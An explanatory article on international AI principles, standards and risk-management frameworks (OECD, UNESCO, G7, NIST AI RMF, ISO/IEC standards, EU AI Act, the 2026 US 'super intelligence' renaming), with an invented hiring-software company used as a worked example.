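# Standards and principles for AI risk management, transparency and oversight across jurisdictions

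## What AI principles and standards are, and who issues them

AI principles and standards are documents in which governments, international organisations and standards bodies set out how organisations should develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). They mainly cover how to manage risk, disclose what a system does, keep it under human control, make it reliable, and decide who is accountable for its results. In May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) issued the first set that governments had agreed on together. Most later documents are voluntary, but a company may have to follow one because a customer has written it into a contract or a law refers to it.

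### Types of document

The documents range from short statements of values to enforceable rules, and their titles don't reliably show which kind they are. For example, a voluntary US handbook and a Council of Europe treaty both have "framework" in their names.

A principle is a general statement of what AI should be or do, such as that it should be transparent, with no test of compliance. The OECD AI Principles are the best-known set. If a company endorses them, no auditor could find it in breach, because the text does not specify how much transparency is enough.

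Codes of conduct are narrower and list actions that a particular group should take. In October 2023, the Group of Seven (G7) published a voluntary code for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Its eleven actions include testing a system before release and reporting publicly on its limits.

Guidance describes methods in more detail. The most widely cited example is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first issued in January 2023. NIST wrote it over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern (deciding who is responsible for what), Map (working out what a system is for and whom it could affect), Measure (testing it) and Manage (acting on the results). Users can write a "profile" that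 adapts these functions to one setting, such as hiring, and to their own resources and risk tolerance. NIST is now revising version 1.0.

A technical standard is a document agreed through a standards body that sets requirements, methods or vocabulary for repeated use. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines terms such as "machine learning" and "AI system" so that engineers and auditors in different countries mean the same thing by them. Management-system standards are also technical standards, but they cover how an organisation runs its processes, not how a product performs. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. A company can meet it in full and still sell a model that makes poor predictions, although the required processes should make that less likely.

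Law is the only type that a public authority can enforce against an organisation that never agreed to it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest example. It prohibits some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones and provides for fines.

### The issuing bodies

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. Its AI principles are a recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding, and non-member countries can also adhere to them. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a much wider membership. Its 193 member states, which did not then include the United States, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the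 EU also takes part. It has no permanent staff, so the OECD runs the questionnaire through which companies report how they follow the G7 code.

Formal international standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its subcommittee for AI, SC 42, started work in 2017. The members are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft the standards and then vote on them. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It adopts some of SC 42's standards and writes others, mainly to support the AI Act. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, publishes a separate series of standards on ethics in system design, including a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

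NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It does not regulate AI companies, and its AI guidance is free to download, whereas ISO and IEC sell most of their standards. NIST also houses a centre that tests advanced models. This autumn the centre's name changed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, the Trump administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information.

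National governments issue documents of every type. Singapore published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, a few months before the OECD principles. Regulators of particular industries add their own guidance, which can influence a company more than its voluntary wording suggests. In a recent example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework of sixteen components for judging how a bank uses AI (OCC, 2026). Examiners are to consider the consequences of a failure more than the sophistication of the technology, so a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The framework creates no new legal duty, but banks have good reason to read it because their examiners will use it.

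### "Voluntary", "certifiable" and "harmonised"

A voluntary document is one that no law obliges an organisation to follow. A document published as voluntary can still become binding on a particular company. For example, if a bank requires its software suppliers to apply the NIST AI RMF, those suppliers have a contractual duty to apply it, though it stays voluntary for everyone else.

A standard is certifiable if an outside auditor can check an organisation or product against it and confirm the result in writing. To be certifiable, it must contain requirements, which ISO and IEC mark with the word "shall"; they use "should" for recommendations. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and organisations can obtain certificates against it. ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, contains only recommendations, so it is not certifiable. The NIST AI RMF is not certifiable either, because it describes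 outcomes to aim for, and NIST runs no certification scheme for it. A supplier that advertises itself as "NIST AI RMF certified" has bought that certification from a private firm.

Certification is an outside body's written confirmation that an organisation or product meets a standard. ISO does not certify anyone itself. Certification bodies, many of them commercial firms, do this work, and their auditors examine records and interview staff. Accreditation is official confirmation that a certification body is competent and impartial. It comes from an accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or DAkkS in Germany. A firm without accreditation can still sell certificates, so a customer who receives one should look for the accreditation body's mark.

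In EU law, a harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must prove by other means that it complies. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act, so certification against it does not create this presumption.

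### Chronology, 2019 to 2026

Principles came first, followed in 2023 by detailed guidance, a code of conduct and a certifiable standard as governments reacted to the spread of generative AI. The first broad law took effect in stages from 2024. US federal policy has leaned towards voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order directed agencies to establish a voluntary framework for working with AI developers, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

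| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD adopts its AI Principles |
| November 2021 | UNESCO's member states adopt the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence |
| January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI RMF, version 1.0 |
| May 2023 | European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the planned AI Act |
| October 2023 | G7 publishes its code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
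| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
| May 2024 | OECD revises its principles |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | OECD opens the Hiroshima reporting framework, the questionnaire on the G7 code |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 calls for a voluntary framework with AI developers |
| September 2026 | US Executive Order 14434 replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage |
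| November 2026 | NIST publishes a report and a draft with "SI" in their titles |

### "Super intelligence" in US federal usage

US documents from late 2026 use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for the same technology that earlier ones called "artificial intelligence". President Donald Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025 (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). He announced the new name in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, and a State Department official then told American diplomats to change every reference to AI in their documents and positions. On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Technology executives signed a separate accord on SI the same day (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs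 executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

The order requires executive branch agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Under the policy clause Hendrix quotes, agencies also "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, the White House justified the change by saying that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

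Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording under the executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), unless an agency, the president or Congress later changes them. The fullest account is the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The order defines SI using the definition of AI that Congress enacted in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act: a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, which ended on 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Only Congress could enact such a proposal.

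Some agencies have slightly broadened the borrowed definition. A footnote in the OCC framework defines SI as everything the statute covers as AI, "as well as the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". The added phrase echoes the order's policy clause but gives a bank no criterion for deciding whether a system is covered, so the bank must rely on the statutory part of the definition.

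NIST has to use the new term because it is part of the executive branch, and Wiley Rein notes that NIST has stated on its website that it is updating its communications accordingly. Its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), is an old page with a new heading, and NIST last modified it the day after the order. As an existing document, the AI RMF keeps its original name, including on that page. New publications use the new term. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report, IR 8621, on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, over four months before the order. On 24 November, CAISSI asked for comments on a draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" here means how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without one.

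The new name has one drawback for readers: it was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* a week before the order. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. In federal documents, the name now also covers systems as simple as a spam filter.

For companies, the difficulty is mostly clerical, though it could grow. Dickey observes in *AI by any other name?* that international standards, state laws and company policies still refer to AI, and that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies that often, but perhaps not always, describe the same systems. If Congress adopted a definition of SI that differed from the current definition of AI, the two terms would no longer be interchangeable, and companies would have to check which systems each one covers.

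### Larkmoor, an invented company

The worked examples all concern Larkmoor, an invented company. It is headquartered in Dublin, employs about 300 people and sells software that screens job applicants. The software reads CVs and written answers, scores each applicant and shows recruiters a ranked list. Larkmoor built it on a general-purpose language model from an outside developer. Its customers are employers in the EU, the United States and Singapore. Larkmoor also uses the software to fill its own vacancies.

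Each type of document applies to Larkmoor differently. It can endorse the OECD principles on its website without anyone checking that it follows them. Its engineers can organise their tests around the NIST AI RMF, for which no official certificate exists, and it can pay an accredited certification body to audit its processes against ISO/IEC 42001. Larkmoor has less choice under the AI Act, because software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the act's list of high-risk uses. The act treats Larkmoor as a "provider" because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and treats its customers as "deployers" because they use it. Larkmoor is also a deployer when it uses the system to screen its own applicants.

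In the United States, no general federal AI statute applies to Larkmoor, but state and city rules do, including a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Singapore's AI governance framework is voluntary, but the country's data protection law applies to the CVs. If a US federal agency considered buying the software, its paperwork would probably use the term "SI system". Larkmoor's compliance staff would add that term beside "AI system" in their inventory, check that both refer to the same product, and leave the existing contracts unchanged.

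## What the international principles ask for and where they differ

The OECD, UNESCO and the G7 issued the three international texts that later AI guidance most often builds on. All three favour AI that is transparent, safe and accountable, but the OECD wrote for anyone who builds or runs an AI system, UNESCO mainly for governments, and the G7 for organisations that develop the most advanced models.

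### The OECD principles

The OECD's governing council adopted the principles on 22 May 2019, after more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society had met four times to do preparatory work. The following month, leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and other countries outside the OECD, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD text.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for all "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life from design to retirement. The first concerns well-being, inclusive growth and the environment. The second covers the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and lists human oversight among its safeguards. The other three are about transparency, robustness and accountability. The document also has five recommendations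 for governments, on subjects such as research funding and training workers.

Under the transparency principle, organisations should help people understand what a system can and cannot do, and tell them when they are dealing with one, including at work. They should also explain what led to a particular output, but only "where feasible and useful". People harmed by an output should get enough information to challenge it. A company that finds explanations too costly could say they are not "feasible" and still claim to follow the principle.

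The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that generative AI is covered. In May 2024 it added provisions on misinformation and misuse. It also added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

The OECD expects governments that adhere to the principles to do their best to implement them. It follows up mainly through reports. An OECD committee must report on implementation by May 2029 and at least every ten years after that. Its 2024 report, which is the OECD's assessment of its own work, concluded that governments were implementing the principles and that the principles remained relevant.

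### The UNESCO Recommendation

Government representatives negotiated UNESCO's text in online sessions in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). The General Conference adopted the text unanimously on 23 November, with the support of China and the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but has given notice that it will leave at the end of 2026.

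UNESCO (2021) recommends that states apply its text "on a voluntary basis", through legislation if necessary. The text is much longer than the OECD's and in places more specific. For example, it says that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can correct the decision. It also says that companies and governments should protect whistle-blowers, and that a person should make the final determination where a decision is hard to reverse or may involve life and death. The text rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

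AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) praised the recommendation's language on surveillance and on the rights of affected people, and complained that the European Commission's draft AI Act had nothing like it. The final act does include an enforceable ban on some forms of social scoring.

UNESCO follows up country by country with a "readiness assessment", which examines a state's laws, institutions and infrastructure and leads to an action plan. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a UNESCO figure of nearly 60 countries involved, largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. India launched its assessment at a summit in New Delhi this year, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The assessments can show a government where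 its institutions are weak, but they do not test whether any company follows the principles.

### The G7 guiding principles and code

In October 2023, the G7 published eleven guiding principles alongside its code of conduct, which turns them into more detailed actions. According to the *Documents of Achievement* of the Hiroshima AI Process, the wider framework also includes principles for "all AI actors". These extend the list to people who use advanced systems and add a twelfth principle on responsible use.

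The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is the most technical of the three texts. Under the code, developers should test a system before release and at several later points, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The G7 lists risks for them to consider, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Developers should also publish a report on each significant new release, share information about incidents, protect the model's files from theft and, where feasible, mark AI-generated content.

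None of the eleven actions in the G7 code concerns human oversight. The code covers the risk that a model might replicate itself, but it does not call for a person who can approve, reverse or stop what a system does in use. This may be because the code is addressed to developers of general-purpose models, who often cannot know who will use their models or for what. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools, and the main result is the OECD's public reporting questionnaire.

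### National and regional guidance

Several governments have turned similar principles into advice for organisations. Singapore published the second edition of its *Model AI Governance Framework* in 2020 and has since added companion documents on generative AI (2024) and on AI agents (2026), systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2024) sets out separate advice for developers, providers and business users. India's electronics ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025.

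China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from a national committee on cybersecurity standards, reached version 2.0 in September 2025. The framework is guidance, but companies in China must also follow binding rules on generative AI and on labelling its output. Australia's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) condenses earlier advice into six practices. The UK set out five principles in a 2023 policy paper and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024.

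| Issuer | Transparency | Human oversight | Robustness | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Disclose AI use; explain outputs where feasible | A safeguard for human rights; ability to override | Safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse | According to role; keep records that allow tracing |
| UNESCO | Give reasons for decisions that affect rights | A person decides in matters of life and death | Prevent harm and vulnerability to attack | A person or legal entity is always responsible |
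| G7 code | Public report on each significant release | No specific action | Testing before and after release; strong security | Published policies on governance and risk |
| Singapore | Tell people that AI is in use; explain decisions | Match human involvement to likelihood and severity of harm | Test and monitor regularly | Clear internal roles; shared duties for generative AI |
| Japan | Inform stakeholders to a reasonable extent | Keep systems controllable by people | Stable performance in varied conditions | Name responsible people; divide duties between businesses |
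| China | Publish capabilities and limits; label AI content | Prevent loss of control; no total reliance in key sectors | Guard against attacks and tampered data | Separate duties for developers, providers and users |
| India | Make systems understandable by design | Human oversight as part of "people first" | Safe and resilient systems | Match responsibility to function and risk |
| Australia | Share essential information | Maintain human control | Test and monitor | Decide who is accountable |
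| UK | "Appropriate" transparency and explainability | No separate principle | Safety, security and robustness | Clear governance; a separate principle on redress |
| ASEAN | Disclose AI use and its part in decisions | Match human involvement to risk | Reliable performance, including in unexpected conditions | Deployers answer for decisions and compliance |

Singapore's approach to oversight gives organisations the most practical guidance. An employer there that used software from Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company, would estimate how likely the software is to reject a good candidate and how serious that would be for the candidate. It would then choose whether a recruiter makes every decision, a recruiter supervises and can step in, or the software acts alone. Two employers could choose differently, but an outsider could examine the reasons for each choice. Australia's "maintain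 human control" gives the same employer a goal but leaves the method to the supporting guidance.

### Whose rights, whose security and whose duties

The documents differ most in details that their headings don't show, starting with whose rights they protect. The OECD lists rights of individuals, such as privacy, equality and internationally recognised labour rights, and links them to democratic values. UNESCO's text also covers ecosystems and groups such as women, Indigenous peoples and future generations, and it gives technologically advanced countries a duty of solidarity with poorer ones. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) also puts people at the centre, but it stresses the equal right of all countries to develop AI, whatever their political system. A government could cite that right against foreign criticism of how it uses AI at home.

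The principles differ even more in how they treat state security. In the OECD principles, "security" mostly means that a system resists attack and misuse. The G7 code deals more with public safety, particularly weapons and cyberattacks. UNESCO seeks to limit states' use of surveillance and social scoring, but it also affirms their right to regulate data that passes through their territory.

China's framework lists threats to national security among the risks of AI, and the country's binding 2023 measures on generative AI prohibit content that endangers national security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a foreign company that takes "AI safety" in a Chinese document to mean only the prevention of accidents will overlook the controls on what its system may write.

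The third difference is who has to act. The G7 code places nearly all its actions on developers, UNESCO addresses governments first, and the UK relies on regulators. Japan divides the work among three kinds of business, while the OECD expects everyone to act according to their role.

For Larkmoor, this determines who should act on a fault. Suppose the language model its software uses misreads CVs from people with long career breaks. Under the G7 code, the model's developer should have looked for harmful bias and published significant limitations. Under Japan's guidelines, Larkmoor, as the provider, should tell employers what it knows, and they should use the software within those limits. The OECD text makes all of them accountable "based on their roles", but who compensates a rejected applicant depends on contracts and the law.

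### Agreement on words

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) found wide agreement among 84 documents from governments, companies and other bodies. No principle appeared in all of them, but transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

Later counts had similar results. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and found fairness in all of them, but human control of technology in only 69%. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa et al., 2023) reviewed 200 documents and again found that transparency and related ideas were the most common, appearing in more than 80%.

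These figures overstate the agreement. A count gives a passing mention of transparency the same weight as a detailed duty to explain decisions. The documents are also not independent. The G7 wrote its code to build on the OECD principles, so some overlap was certain. Guidelines from Europe and North America make up a large part of the samples, so the samples are weaker evidence of opinion elsewhere.

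Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents agreed less on what their shared terms meant. Some guidelines treated transparency as the release of code or data, others as explanations for ordinary people. The guidelines also held different parties responsible, from individual developers to whole companies, and disagreed over whether an AI system could itself be held accountable.

Larkmoor could publish a thorough report on its software's error rates, which is roughly what the G7 code means by transparency. A rejected applicant might read it and still not know why she was rejected, although UNESCO's text entitles her to ask. A survey would count both documents as a "yes" for transparency. The UNESCO vote may also overstate agreement, because governments with very different surveillance practices approved a passage against mass surveillance that does not define the term.

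### Can principles secure good conduct?

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), a philosopher of technology, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that such vagueness is only part of the problem. His argument rests on a comparison with medicine, whose ethics also uses a few broad principles, such as doing no harm and respecting patients' choices. Medicine has four supports for these principles that AI development lacked:

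- Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers answer to employers and shareholders, whose interests can conflict with those of the people affected.
- Medicine has a long professional history that defines what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
- Hospitals have tested ways of applying principles to cases, such as ethics committees. AI developers had few methods for turning "fairness" into a design decision.
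- Doctors can lose their licence or face a lawsuit. Few equivalent penalties existed for AI developers.

Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on principles might hide deep political disagreement, and that companies could use it to delay regulation. He suggested measures such as licensing developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to the conduct of organisations than of individual engineers, but did not propose abandoning principles.

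Since 2019, the last two gaps have narrowed because standards now offer methods and the EU AI Act provides for penalties. The first is as wide as before, because statements of principle don't change Larkmoor's commercial incentives. Its customers are employers, who want to fill vacancies quickly. The applicants don't pay Larkmoor and can't take their business elsewhere.

Defenders of principles reply that they were never meant to work alone. Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) accepts that principles are a poor starting point for design rules, but argues that their main value is in shaping the culture of the field. Governments make the more practical argument that principles give later standards and laws a common vocabulary. When the OECD announced the 2024 revision of its principles, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented them as a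 way to help national policies work together.

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best evidence for this reply. The EU AI Act's definition closely follows the OECD's 2023 wording. The US statutory definition, which federal agencies now apply to "super intelligence", is almost the same as the OECD's 2019 wording. Larkmoor's lawyers can therefore use much the same analysis in Dublin and New York to decide whether its software is covered.

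Even here, the wording has begun to diverge. The 2023 version includes systems that produce "content" and objectives that are only implicit, while the older American version mentions neither. The difference is unlikely to matter for software that ranks applicants, since a ranking is a recommendation under either version. It has been harder to agree on terms for values. According to the ITU, "fairness" and "accountability" in the UNESCO text remain open to interpretation in each context.

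### Human control in the statements of late 2026

In November 2026 several governments began to favour the phrase "human control", again with more than one meaning. The United States and China had agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and in September to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the two presidents had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

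Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The English text still uses "artificial intelligence". It attributes the call to Xi alone and mentions no agreement on military uses.

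The American account came a day later and was more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. He described the scope as "any military decisions" at one point and as only major operations at another. The difference is large, because the narrower scope could leave out systems that select individual targets within an operation that a person has already approved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers someone who only watches a screen.

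Britain's proposal concerns civilian AI development above all. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI systems, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact:

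- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Much of this repeats earlier texts. The OECD already recommends an ability to override systems, and the G7 code covers outside testing and sharing information about incidents. The first guardrail would fill the G7 code's gap on human oversight if governments turned it into a specific duty for developers. The third could go further than the code by letting outsiders check a company's overall risk management as well as test its models. Unlike the accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September, the Compact would be an agreement between governments.

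The proposed agreement has no published text or signatories yet. Britain hopes to secure it during its 2027 G20 presidency and is prioritising this over its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

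## How risks and effects on people are assessed

Organisations use two kinds of study to judge how much risk a particular AI system carries and how much is too much, which principles alone do not settle. A risk assessment estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, so that managers can decide what to do. An impact assessment examines in a structured way how a system may affect people and society, rather than the organisation that runs it. The main guides are the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894 for risk assessment, and ISO/IEC 42005 and the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method for impact assessment.

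### Basic terms

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can affect individuals, communities, organisations, society or the environment. ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Under that definition, harm to people outside an organisation may count for little unless avoiding it is one of the organisation's objectives.

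Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen, expressed as a number or a rating such as "rare". Severity is how bad the consequences would be, including how many people would suffer them and whether they are reversible. An organisation judges the result against its risk criteria, which it should write down before it sees any test results. Otherwise it could choose a limit that its product already meets.

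Treatment means acting on a risk. The AI RMF lists four options: reduce the risk, transfer it, avoid it by dropping the use, or accept it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. Transfer usually protects only the organisation. If Larkmoor, the invented applicant-screening company, bought insurance against discrimination claims, the insurer would pay its legal costs, but a wrongly rejected applicant would still not have the job.

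### The four functions of the NIST AI RMF

The framework's core lists 72 outcomes, called subcategories, under the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), in the policy archive AGORA, reproduces most of them. Organisations may choose from the list, which is not a checklist. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first, continue with Map, and then move between Measure and Manage as the system changes.

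| Function | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Laws, the organisation's aims, its attitude to risk | Policies, named responsibilities, trained staff, an inventory of AI systems |
| Map | The system's purpose, users, setting and components; outsiders' views | A list of possible effects with their likelihood and size; a first decision on whether to go ahead |
| Measure | The risks found under Map | Test results, and a record of what nobody could measure |
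| Manage | Results from Map and Measure; the resources available | Priorities, a response to each major risk, a record of residual risk |

Under Govern, Larkmoor's senior executives would take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (subcategory Govern 2.3). The company would also plan for failures of the language model it buys from an outside developer (Govern 6.2).

Map starts with the software's purpose. Larkmoor would write down which jobs and languages the software covers and what recruiters should not use it for. Map 1.5 calls on the company to determine and document its risk tolerance, or how much risk it is ready to bear. Map 5.1 calls for identifying the likelihood and magnitude of each effect, good or bad, based on evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Larkmoor should then know enough to decide whether to build the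 product.

Under Measure, the company tests for the risks on the list, starting with the most significant. Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias. Measure 1.3 calls for people who did not build the system to help assess it, either independent assessors or the company's own experts. NIST acknowledges that laboratory results may not hold in real use, and that the developer of a model may measure risk differently from the company that builds on it. It also notes that a human baseline is hard to set, because AI systems carry out different tasks from people and perform them differently.

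Under Manage, Larkmoor decides whether the software achieves its purpose and whether to release it (Manage 1.1). It also considers alternatives that do not use AI (Manage 2.1), which here would mean recruiters reading every CV. It documents the residual risks to customers and other users (Manage 1.4).

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

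| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data, including sensitive facts that a model infers |
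| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources for training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse performance for some groups or languages; outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance, unjustified distrust, emotional attachment |
| Information integrity | Cheap production of misleading content, including disinformation |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
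| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works; exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse images; intimate images made without consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Outside data, models or software of unclear origin or quality |

For each risk, the profile suggests actions and links them to subcategories of the main framework. For example, it suggests that an organisation set minimum performance thresholds and check them before approving a release. It also suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, and contracts that let the organisation examine its suppliers' methods.

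Several of the risks apply to Larkmoor because it builds on a language model. The model could confabulate when it summarises a CV, for instance by leaving out a degree or inventing one. Recruiters could trust the ranking too much. Larkmoor cannot inspect the model's training data, so it may be unable to trace a bias to its source.

### The revision and the critical-infrastructure profile

NIST is still revising version 1.0 of the framework and has not issued a version 2.0, although some websites announce one. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among its future work but gave no date.

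The instruction applies most directly to Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk. Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, could also change. Fairness testing under Measure 2.11 is not on the White House's list, though an editor who read "equity" broadly might shorten that measure. Larkmoor would need the test whatever the framework contains, because EU and US discrimination law applies to hiring. Its contracts should name the version of the framework they refer to.

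NIST is also preparing a profile for critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and transport. So far it has published only a concept note (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), in which it describes what the profile should cover and invites operators to help write it. The examples include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks, and monitoring systems that detect when a plant has moved outside the conditions in which engineers tested them. The note emphasises predictable behaviour, safe failure and old equipment that operators cannot easily replace. These concerns differ from Larkmoor's, since an employer can switch off a screening tool and read CVs by hand, while a grid operator may have no safe way to switch off a control system at short notice.

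### ISO/IEC 23894 and the general risk standard

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, takes the process in ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI. The process has a clearer order than the NIST framework:

1. Set the scope, the context and the risk criteria.
2. Identify risks: their sources, the events that could follow and the consequences.
3. Analyse how likely and how severe each one is.
4. Evaluate the results by comparing them with the criteria.
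5. Treat the risks that exceed the criteria, and check what remains.

Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout the process. The AI-specific material lists objectives that an organisation might otherwise overlook, such as fairness and explainability, and typical sources of risk, such as poor training data and a high level of automation. The standard also links the process to the stages of a system's life.

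A company can use the two documents together. The NIST text gives more guidance on what to test. The ISO text gives more on how to reach a decision, because it makes comparing risks with criteria a separate step, though neither document supplies the criteria. A company that already manages its other risks under ISO 31000 will find ISO/IEC 23894 easier to adopt, and can also use it to build the risk process that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

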